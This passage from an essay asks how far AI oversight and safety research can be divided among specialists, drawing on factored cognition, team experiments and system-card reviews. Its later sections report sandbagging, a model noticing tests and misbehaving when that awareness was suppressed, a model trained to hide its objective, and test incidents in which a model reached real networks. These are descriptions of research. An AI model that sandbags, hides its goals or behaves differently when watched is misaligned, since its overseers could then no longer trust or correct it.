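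Simon also tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. When the telephone rings, whatever they are holding falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he has to start again after every call. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when a call comes. If the chance of a call is 1% for each part added, Hora finishes a unit without interruption about 90% of the time, while Tempus finishes a watch on about one attempt in 23,000.

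It helps even more if people can tell that one part is right before they have finished the others. A burglar opening a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. Ten burglars who divided the combinations among themselves would still need about 5 billion billion each. But if each dial clicks at the right setting, one burglar needs about 500 attempts, and ten burglars with a dial each need at most 100. In the formalisation projects, Lean gave this kind of signal by accepting each correct lemma. A reviewer with a plausible explanation for part of an AI model's behaviour often gets no such signal that the explanation is right.

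### Choosing where to divide

Programmers can choose where to divide a system they are building. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas compared two ways to divide a small program that makes an alphabetical index. The obvious way gives each programmer one stage of the process, such as reading the lines, sorting them or printing them. But every programmer then has to know how the program stores the lines, and has to change their code if the storage method changes. Parnas recommended listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them from the other modules. A change in storage method then affects only one module.

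A company can divide the review of a model by stage, assigning one reviewer to the training data, another to the training and a third to the tests. If all three rely on the same assumption about how customers will use the model and it turns out to be wrong, they may all have to revise their findings.

How much people need to coordinate depends on where the boundaries between subtasks fall. In the computer simulations of *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination* (2024), no method of coordination significantly improved a team's results when its subtasks were separate. When the subtasks affected one another more widely, teams did better if members talked or made their decisions in sequence. But deciding in sequence adds serial steps, so people may have to wait.

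### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into small questions that people answer without seeing the whole. Specialists on an ordinary project know what they are contributing to, whereas someone in factored cognition may help solve a physics problem without knowing that their part has anything to do with physics.

The idea comes from proposals by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wanted to train AI systems to imitate people's judgement. It is much easier to collect thousands of examples of ten minutes' thought than a single example of ten years' thought, so he asked what people could achieve in short periods if each could pass questions to others, who could pass on smaller questions in turn. Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to test this, partly because of its interest in oversight. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains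 that people can supervise reasoning more easily if they can see its separate steps than if they see only the final result.

Some questions divide perfectly. For example, how many ways can you write 5 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers? The first person notices that every such sum either contains a 4 or uses no number above 3. Only one sum contains a 4, which is 4 + 1. The first person then asks a second person how many ways there are to write 5 with no number above 3.

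The second person splits this question in the same way. If a sum includes a 3, the other numbers must add up to 2, and there are two ways to do that: 2 or 1 + 1. A third person counts the sums that use no number above 2 and finds three: 2 + 2 + 1, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The second person adds the two sums that include a 3 and reports five to the first person, who adds one and gets six. The second and third people never needed to know the original question.

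The same rule works if we replace 5 with 100, for which the answer is 190,569,291. People would have to answer about 2,600 questions, provided nobody answered the same one twice. At a minute each, one person would need about 43 hours. A group of any size would still need about two and a half hours, because the longest chain of questions in which each depends on the answer to the one before is nearly 150 questions long. Dividing the work therefore makes it at most about 18 times faster. The hardest part of the problem is discovering the rule, which somebody has to do before anyone can divide the work.

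Factored cognition could also help the thirty people who divided a long safety report among themselves. One person could find out whether the tested model had internet access, another whether the released model has it, and a third could judge whether a result for one model applies to the other. Somebody still has to think of asking these questions, and a standard list would help much less with new problems than with familiar ones.

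### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber tested a simple form of the idea, with advice from Owain Evans and the team at Ought. The 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player received a problem and began writing notes and code. After ten minutes, a new player who had not yet seen the problem or the first player's work took over.

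A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. The relay players started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. In that time, people working alone at the expected speed would have solved at least 32. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because 15 of the problems had five players or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes of work. But 41 players worked on one problem for a total of almost seven hours without solving it. A single wrong line of code was still there at the end, probably because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

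One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, this player spent the whole turn reading. Turns went best when the notes contained a small task that made sense by itself. On one problem about prime numbers, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do without understanding the rest. Work on such a task, like Hora's units of ten parts, was not lost at the next interruption.

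Short turns are inefficient because every player has to catch up first. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, while a thirty-minute turn leaves 22. Tripling the turn therefore allows eleven times as much new work. As the notes grow, catching up may take the whole turn, and then adding more players doesn't help.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at such problems in relay than alone. They had not compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might improve with practice. They also could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the difficulty. Since the players took turns, even a successful relay would not have shown that a group can finish sooner than one person. We learn more from the experiment about how hard it is to hand over half-finished thinking in writing,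 which Naur and Collins had also observed.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In later experiments, Ought gave people separate pieces of a problem instead of having them take turns on the whole. Ought (2020) tested this approach on short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they had no supporting steps to judge. They did better when they could judge the steps, whether the argument had one level of supporting claims or two. However, they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for short arguments.

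Such errors matter more in longer arguments. If each judge is right about 90% of steps, a valid argument with ten steps passes all ten judges only 35% of the time. With three judges for each step and a majority vote, it passes 75% of the time, and with five, 92%. The extra judges add little elapsed time because they can all work at once.

These figures rest on the assumptions that the judges make their mistakes independently and that a person can judge a step without seeing the others. The second assumption isn't always true. If "safe" means "refused the test questions" in step two and "will not harm anyone" in step seven, both steps may look valid to people who each see only one. Hiring more judges for each step would not reveal the problem, but one person who read both steps might notice it.

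### The case against splitting problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks everyone should have expected the relay to fail. In a 2022 post that he describes as a deliberately one-sided rant, he argues that people are bad at dividing mental work, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows this. A relay participant had told him that people mostly repeated one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn.

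Wentworth also gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. Only the owner knows what the business needs, and only the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract. People have had this problem for centuries and could have made a lot of money by solving it, but still have no good general solution.

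The example shows that dividing knowledge has a drawback, but not that it is a mistake. An owner who needs a contract next week has time to hire a lawyer but not to train as one. Similarly, a company with a few months to review a model can bring together specialists in security, biology and psychology much sooner than it can train one person in all three.

Wentworth also worries about large hierarchies in which people pass findings upwards. At each level, people tend to pass on the most persuasive ones. In a very large group, the findings that reach the top may be extremely persuasive without being true, even if everyone is honest. Adding reviewers would make this worse by producing more findings to choose from, unless somebody checked the findings on the way up.

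Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he had predicted much of the relay result before anyone played. He thought that if a problem would take one person 45 minutes, the fifth player might solve it without using the first four players' notes. For a harder problem, he guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person, and might never succeed. He would have been considerably more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes.

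Shah still thinks Wentworth relies too much on human organisations. In Christiano's proposals, copies of one AI system would do the work. They would all pursue the task instead of their own interests, and developers could work out an elaborate method of cooperation once and use it for every copy. The copies could also far outnumber any organisation's staff, and would face fewer outside rules. Little of this applies to human overseers, since a company has to train each person separately and cannot copy its best reviewer. Wentworth's evidence therefore counts for more when the overseers are people, although it consists of impressions from working life, not measurements. He and Shah agree that a small team can do better than one person.

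In the same discussion, Wei Dai suspected that organisations waste effort largely because their members want different things. If so, a review team with a shared purpose might avoid most of the waste. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another commenter, who had worked in many engineering teams, agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone. But they do it by constantly explaining things to one another, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best fix for a laser problem may be to change an algorithm, which someone who knows only about lasers would not think of. According to this commenter, a project would collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

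If, for example, each of the ten engineers works for 500 hours and spends the first 100 learning the whole design, they have 4,000 hours left for designing. A hundred people working 50 hours each also put in 5,000 hours, but none of them finishes learning the design. More engineers could help if each stayed long enough, but no team could finish in less than the 100 hours each member needs to learn the design.

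### Plans that people cannot change

A company could try to avoid much of this learning by planning the work so well that nobody needs to see beyond their own task. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied what happens when people follow such a plan. They observed 22 online workers in six teams. Each team had a complex web development goal and a workflow that divided the job into tasks beforehand.

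The workflows helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when they learned something new. Retelny and her coauthors suggest that all sufficiently complex work requires such changes, so a better workflow might not solve the problem. Six teams are too few to establish this, but people reviewing AI are likely to face the same difficulty. A surprising result in the first week can make half of the planned tests pointless and new ones necessary, so somebody has to understand the work well enough to change the plan.

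### When do groups do better than individuals?

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people assigned students to rooms. They tried to satisfy the students' preferences while following rules, such as that two particular students could not share a room. The easiest problem had six students, four rooms and two rules, and the hardest had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The experiment compared 234 people who worked alone with 196 groups of three, whose members could exchange typed messages and move students at the same time.

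The researchers also drew sets of three from the people who worked alone, to compare groups with the best of three individuals. On the hardest version, groups were as fast as the fastest of the three and scored higher for the time they took than any of them. On the easiest version, groups did worse than the best individuals on both measures. Overall, the highest-scoring individuals scored slightly higher than the groups.

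Working together added a roughly fixed amount of time, because groups kept looking after finding their best solution and then had to agree on an answer. The benefit was greater on harder versions, where groups found their best solution sooner. Groups failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. The larger inspection teams at Lucent may have made a similar mistake when they rejected real defects in meetings.

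The experiment's efficiency measure uses elapsed time, not person-hours. If three people finish as soon as the fastest would have alone, they have used three times the hours without saving any time. A company would not finish sooner by adding two people to its fastest reviewer, but if it doesn't know who that is, a group would probably save time, since groups were faster than the average person on the harder versions.

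Even the advantage on hard tasks may depend on how people communicate. *Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task with 85 people but let the groups talk by video. They found the opposite pattern. Groups did better than individuals on easy tasks, but on harder ones they averaged 90% of the maximum score, compared with 94% for individuals. The difference on the harder tasks could be due to chance, and even these tasks were much easier than the hardest ones in the 2021 experiment. One person in each group also shared their screen, so the others may have left most of the work to that person.

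*The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) compared individuals with groups of three and six on 20 tasks, with 1,231 participants. Groups beat the average individual on 19 tasks, but the best individual on only five. As in 2021, small groups gained more over the average person on harder versions of the room task. In a game of Whac-a-Mole, however, they did worse relative to individuals as the game got harder, so we can't decide when to use a group from difficulty alone.

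The best predictor of how well groups did was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups also tended to do better when a task had separate subtasks, and worse when people could not be sure that a solution would work. Unscrambling words was one of the best tasks for groups, and moral reasoning one of the worst. These were short tasks. They also differed in many ways, so we can't be certain which difference mattered. But the pattern agrees with the example of the safe, in which dividing the work helped most when each dial clicked. Counting refused requests resembles unscrambling words, while deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is more like moral reasoning.

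If people cannot recognise the right answer, adding more of them can make the result worse, as *The more the merrier* found for some complex problems. For example, if 40% of reviewers would answer a question correctly on their own and the rest would all make the same mistake, a group of eleven has a 99.6% chance of including at least one person with the right answer. The group will almost always be right if that person can prove the answer to the others, but if it votes instead, it will be right only 25% of the time, less often than a single reviewer chosen at random.

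*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published by Yubin Kim and colleagues in December 2025, tested AI agents rather than people, comparing single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different aspects separately, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The teams had about the same total computing budget as the single agents, so any computing they used to communicate left less for the task. A company that hires more reviewers adds hours instead of dividing a fixed number among more people, so it might not see such a large loss. But on a task whose steps depend on one another, the new reviewers might still spend most of those hours waiting for and informing their colleagues.

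## Does AI safety research need years in sequence?

Reviewers can use only the methods that exist when they study a model. Those methods, and the concepts reviewers need to interpret what they find, come from AI safety research. A review takes weeks or months, but developing a new way to understand models may take years. If parts of that research have to happen in sequence, a company that starts late cannot catch up by hiring more reviewers or researchers.

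Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a toy model in 2022 to argue that AI safety research needs years in sequence. In the model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in separate pieces of five years each. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on these four pieces at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them sooner, because every step depends on the one before.

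Forty people are enough to finish everything in those 25 years. Four take the long pieces, and the other 36 do five short pieces each. As in Amdahl's law, adding people eventually stops helping, so four thousand would also need 25 years.

If dangerously capable AI is 26 years away, the forty people finish a year before it arrives. If it arrives in 24 years, all four long pieces still need another year, even if thousands of people have already completed the shorter work. Soares was criticising researchers who make AI more capable and justify this by saying that their work advances alignment even more. In his model, such researchers could complete all 900 person-years of shorter work and still make failure certain by bringing dangerously capable AI two years closer.

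Soares also imagines a colleague who expects many more people to work on safety once dangerous AI is close, so that even a few calendar years will contain many researcher-years. He answers that this helps only if little of the research has to happen in sequence.

The toy model shows the consequences of a long chain, but it is not evidence that one exists. If the long pieces took ten years instead of 25, losing two of the 26 years would do no harm.

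### Why the chain might be long

Soares expects the search for the right concepts to take longest. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often develops around slightly wrong ideas. A new generation learns those ideas well enough to see what is wrong with them, and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough however many people take part. One reader estimated that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, and could not think of any group that had done it faster.

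Christiano described a smaller change of this kind in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. He once thought an AI system would need to know exactly what people want over the very long term. Over about six years, he came to think it only needs to respect their short-term preferences well enough for them to stay in control and correct its course.

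Soares concedes that research is easier to divide the closer it comes to observing how existing systems behave. He thinks that if researchers had comprehensible models and good tools for seeing inside them, a "large army" of people could study an artificial mind and come to understand fairly well what it was thinking. He can imagine most of the person-years going into this work, but he doubts that researchers will get that far. On this account, many people could share the review of a model, but only after somebody had developed the tools. Soares does not explain how these people would combine their findings.

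### Does safety research divide less well than other AI research?

More researchers could make things worse if they speed up AI development more than safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) raised this possibility in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, where FAI stands for "friendly AI", or AI that is good for people. Economic growth pays for more researchers of both kinds, but Yudkowsky thought that unfriendly AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". According to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, his reason was that safety research probably relies more on insights that build on one another.

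For example, suppose that building dangerous AI takes 20 years with today's staff and 10 years with twice as many people, while the longest chain of safety research steps that must be done in order takes 15 years either way. With today's staff, safety research finishes five years before dangerous AI is built, but if both fields double in size, it finishes five years after.

In 2013, a commenter objected that a million extra workers that year would not obviously change how much of the relevant AI research people do in parallel, unless a large part of that research was happening that year. The objection was good then, but it is weaker now that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

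Christiano seems to put less weight on calendar time. Wiblin asked him whether people should be pleased if all AI research, including safety research, went 20% faster. Christiano thought it would make little difference to alignment, since everything would happen sooner. But he was assuming that safety research would speed up as much as other AI research, which Yudkowsky disputes.

In another answer, Christiano compared the field as it was with one that had twice as many people, half of whom cared about the long-term future. He accepted that the larger field would leave less time to think about alignment, but still considered it a good trade. So he thought that more people could make up for some lost time, partly by doing more research and partly because he expected such a field to make better decisions.

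Christiano also divided alignment research into three kinds of work that suit different people. One group would think about which approaches could work for very powerful systems. A second would run experiments on human reasoning, including tests of factored cognition, and a third would build the most promising ideas into real AI systems. The groups can work at the same time, although the third may have to wait for ideas from the other two.

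### Researchers who do not "stack"

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many could finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each newcomer with the vision to lead research starts a separate line of work. He names Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and two others, and thinks none of them speeds up the rest much. Research partners and support staff might make one such person about twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue the same direction, but failed.

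Soares thinks new fields often grow this way, because there is so much to explore and few people have an intuition to guide them. But other explanations would leave more room for improvement. One reader blamed incentives, because academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published, while the online forums where much alignment research appeared rewarded people for inventing their own frameworks.

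The field may also have been too small. Another reader, who had worked in academia, guessed that between one in 200 and one in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers think alike and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Even at one in 200, a group of ten researchers has only about a 20% chance of including such a pair. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, of which about 25 would match.

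Approaches to AI safety had already converged somewhat in 2019. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that people at OpenAI who had started from two different approaches were running increasingly similar experiments. He also felt that their thinking had moved closer to that of long-term safety researchers at DeepMind.

### Separate attempts as parallel bets

Researchers who work independently can still save time, because only one of them has to succeed. Soares illustrates his worry with an example in which every attempt succeeds after exactly 30 years, so a hundred attempts in parallel take as long as one. He accepts that real attempts would differ in length, and that adding more would therefore save some time.

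A commenter showed that making many attempts in parallel could save a lot of time. If each attempt takes 30 years on average, and is equally likely to succeed in any year however long it has already run (an exponential distribution), the first of n attempts succeeds after an average of 30/n years. With ten attempts, the first success would come after three years on average, the same as if the researchers had divided the work perfectly among themselves.

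This is too generous, because it implies that somebody who has worked for 20 years is no closer to success than somebody who started yesterday. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which luck matters but every attempt needs a minimum time. If the minimum is ten years and the rest takes 20 more on average, the first of n attempts succeeds after 10 + 20/n years on average.

| Separate attempts | Average years to first success, no minimum | Average years to first success, ten-year minimum |
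|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

With the minimum, going from one attempt to ten saves 18 years, and going from ten to a hundred saves less than two.

These formulas leave out what researchers lose by working separately. Suppose an attempt has three stages, each taking one person ten years on average, with the same chance of success in any year. If ten people work separately, the first to finish all three stages takes just under ten years on average. If everybody could move to the next stage as soon as anybody finished the current one, they would need only three years on average. If they also needed a year to learn each result before building on it, they would need five. Stacking can therefore save a lot of time when research has several steps, as long as people can learn from one another quickly.

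Most attempts may also fail. If each has a one-in-ten chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts works, and a 96% chance with thirty. The odds are worse if the researchers share a blind spot.

People also have to recognise when a method has succeeded. A method might work on every existing model and fail on a more capable one. In that case, more attempts could produce more methods that look successful without producing one that works on more capable models.

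### Theory and experiment

Soares gives Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of work that needs someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. Neither man worked entirely alone. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann introduced Einstein to the geometry he needed, and Jean Dieudonné helped Grothendieck write up his results. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea to the final equations, far less than the 25 years in the toy model.

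One commenter objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide, while engineering can speed up greatly when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another replied that the choice was deliberate, because nobody knew how to align a powerful AI system even in principle, and a large number of engineers could help only after somebody had worked that out. Both can be right if theory comes first and engineering later, but they disagree about whether useful engineering has to wait for the theory.

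Many researchers started work on the problem without waiting. Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of alignment research at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that they had a real angle of attack on the problem "that we can actually iterate on". Iteration also happens in sequence, but each round may take months instead of a generation. Twenty rounds of three months each take five years. More people could learn more from each round, so they might need fewer rounds.

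Experiments also depend on having the right AI models to study, so some years are more valuable than others. One participant in a 2023 discussion suggested that speeding up AI by a year now might delay later progress by half a year. If later years are twice as valuable for safety research, nothing is lost overall. The participant still thought that faster progress had probably become harmful by 2023. In Soares's model, all years count equally, which makes more sense for theoretical work that doesn't require access to AI models.

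But experiments cannot settle everything. Christiano pointed out that ordinary training cannot rule out a catastrophic failure in a situation that has not yet come up, and that people who try to invent such situations will not think of them all. A good theory might cover the cases they miss.

But he thought people might succeed without a complete theory, by trying things out as more capable systems appear. Even if neither a theory nor trial and error worked, he saw more than a one-in-three chance of a good outcome, provided that people recognised the problem and were willing to hold back, for instance by developing AI more slowly. He thought people would need more restraint if they understood less.

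### What could another year or two achieve?

By 2026 the debate was about periods much shorter than 25 years. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk makes sense if researchers are running short rounds of experiments on models that are finally worth studying. In Soares's toy model, a year or two would help only if the long pieces of work were nearly finished.

The formulas for parallel bets show when hiring could replace that extra time. With ten attempts and no minimum time per attempt, the average wait is three years, so the chance of success within one year is 28%. Two more years would raise it to 63%, as would running thirty attempts in the original year. But if every attempt needs at least ten years and all began three years ago, neither the extra people nor the extra two years would help.

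AI may shorten some of this research. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, all the leading developers are gradually settling on using each generation of AI to help align, understand and control the next. AI might find the theory that Soares thought would take people decades, but people might then need years to understand it, as Aaronson expects with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

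The developers' strategy also creates new steps that must happen in order, because a company needs good reason to trust one generation of models before relying on it to judge the next. If people need three months to decide whether they can trust each generation, five generations take at least 15 months. Hiring more people can shorten this only if they can divide the review of each model.

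## Which parts of overseeing an AI model can be divided among specialists?

Companies already divide these reviews, and the safety reports they publish with new models, called system cards, show how. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is over 200 pages long. It has separate chapters on catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's behaviour as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and had outside evaluators run the rest.

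That card appeared on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. No one person could have done all the work for either card in that time, so dividing it helps. How much more it could help depends on what the people doing each task need from the others.

### Biology and cybersecurity tests

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not develop new ones. To assess the risk of new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace rare human experts, because it considers their scarcity the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Only people who know the experts' work can judge this. Someone without laboratory experience may find a model's plan convincing when a virologist can see that it would fail.

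A security engineer who started learning virology when a model finished training would not be ready to review it for years. A company can instead hire a virologist, who did that learning before the model existed. The people who test whether a model can break into computers, or how it responds to someone with an eating disorder, also learned their fields beforehand. A company therefore needs specialists, despite any drawbacks of dividing the review among them.

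These specialists also need little from one another while they work. The biologists can run their tests without knowing how many security holes the model found in a web browser. Adding people would therefore shorten this part of a review until every test had someone to run it. Beyond that point, it would still take at least as long as the longest test.

Outsiders can run some of the tests too. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, which five people could have run at the same time. It did not try to assess whether the model was aligned.

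Knowledge of earlier models also saves testers time. In the biology tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. It still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts, and the testers already knew to look for them.

However, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model was trying. A model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and Anthropic reports its checks for this in the alignment chapter of its September card. The biologists can finish their tests without the alignment researchers, but nobody should rely on a low score until the alignment researchers have considered whether the model was sandbagging.

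### Attacking the safeguards

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Many red-teamers of Anthropic's models look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Each jailbreak is useful to know about by itself, so searchers need almost nothing from one another except agreement on what counts as a jailbreak.

Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme with hundreds of participants. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. The comparison makes sense only because the participants' findings can be added together.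 More participants would help, although the formula for extra reviewers implies that each would add less than the one before.

### Finding incidents in the records

People can also search records of what a model has already done. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It used AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

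The search left out some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic staff noticed these in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other incident as serious.

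Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 850 years of full-time work for one person. People could have divided all of that reading among themselves, since nobody has to read one transcript before another. But the fourth incident wasn't in the original 141,000 transcripts, so no number of extra readers would have found it there, and somebody had to notice that the list was incomplete.

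The incidents resulted from the same kind of mistake. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly and connected Claude to the real internet. Someone who checked only the instructions, or only whether the connection worked, would have found nothing wrong.

### Assessing alignment

People assess alignment to find out whether a model does what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Anthropic's most comprehensive test for this is an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far. Different people can write the scenarios and examine the results, so at first sight this work seems as easy to divide as the biology tests.

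But the results are hard to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this when it assessed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test. Researchers then searched its activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, for patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved, at a rate of 0% to 5% for most of the patterns they tried and 8% to 9% at worst. Random changes to the activations had neither effect.

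Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and the company did not conclude that the model was scheming. Even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor, which had misbehaved about 11% of the time. Still, the people who ran the scenarios could not have learned this by running more of them, and needed colleagues who could study the inside of the model.

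The planted-flaw exercise described earlier gives some idea of how well separate teams do this kind of work. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes training a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim had a few days to find it. The three teams that could examine the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages and read its replies.

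The teams worked separately, so the exercise doesn't show how well people can share one investigation. It is closer to the parallel bets in safety research, in which a company has its answer as soon as any team succeeds. The exercise also suggests that access can matter more than the number of people, since a second team with the fourth team's limited access might well have failed too. But only one team had such limited access, and it may have failed for other reasons.

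Better tools may make up for some missing access. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe its activations in ordinary language, and another to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more the description must have captured. In a similar exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that used these descriptions could succeed even without the training data. Anthropic's researchers also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They confirmed these cases by other methods, because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

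### Why a neural network has no ready-made parts

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Specialists could easily divide this work if a neural network, like an aircraft, had parts with separate jobs. A network's smallest units, called neurons, each combine many numbers into one. If every neuron stood for one concept and every behaviour depended on a few neurons, a company could assign different neurons to different reviewers.

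One neuron can serve several concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a language model that helps produce the word "John" in answers about both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. One behaviour also depends on many neurons, so researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get a single fact wrong.

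Recent work suggests that a model's neurons may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, not only what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and the neurons behind a fact generally stood for related concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with trillions of parameters. Henry notes that Goodfire has not yet begun full audits of models that large.

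If Cammarata is right, thousands of people could each label a share of the neurons, but they would still have to find out how the neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to predict almost as well as with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many in total.

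A reviewer explaining one step of a larger model's work may therefore have to relate far more neurons to one another, even if a colleague has labelled each one correctly. Similarly, someone can know every word in a contract and not notice that clause 4 cancels clause 19. Labelling neurons does not weaken their interactions, and by Simon's criterion a system is easy to divide only if its parts interact weakly.

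### How much work does it take to explain one answer?

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a method for tracing the chains of features, or circuits, that lead a model from a prompt to its answer. They reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a single prompt, even one only tens of words long. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours of work, which a hundred people could finish in 30 hours. But each explanation would cover only one answer, so to predict how the model would respond to a new prompt, somebody would have to find out which mechanisms recur and when the model uses them.

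Prompts of this length are also much simpler than the work that people worry about most, in which a model acts by itself for hours. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team warned that most current methods work poorly on such behaviour, as Henry reports. The team also described its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards more immediate problems.

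Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has prioritised research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. This is urgent partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

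This change makes the work easier to divide, because one group can investigate why a model covered up a forbidden action while another investigates a different incident. Each investigation still has steps that must be done in order, so running five at once completes more of them in the same time but doesn't necessarily shorten any of them.

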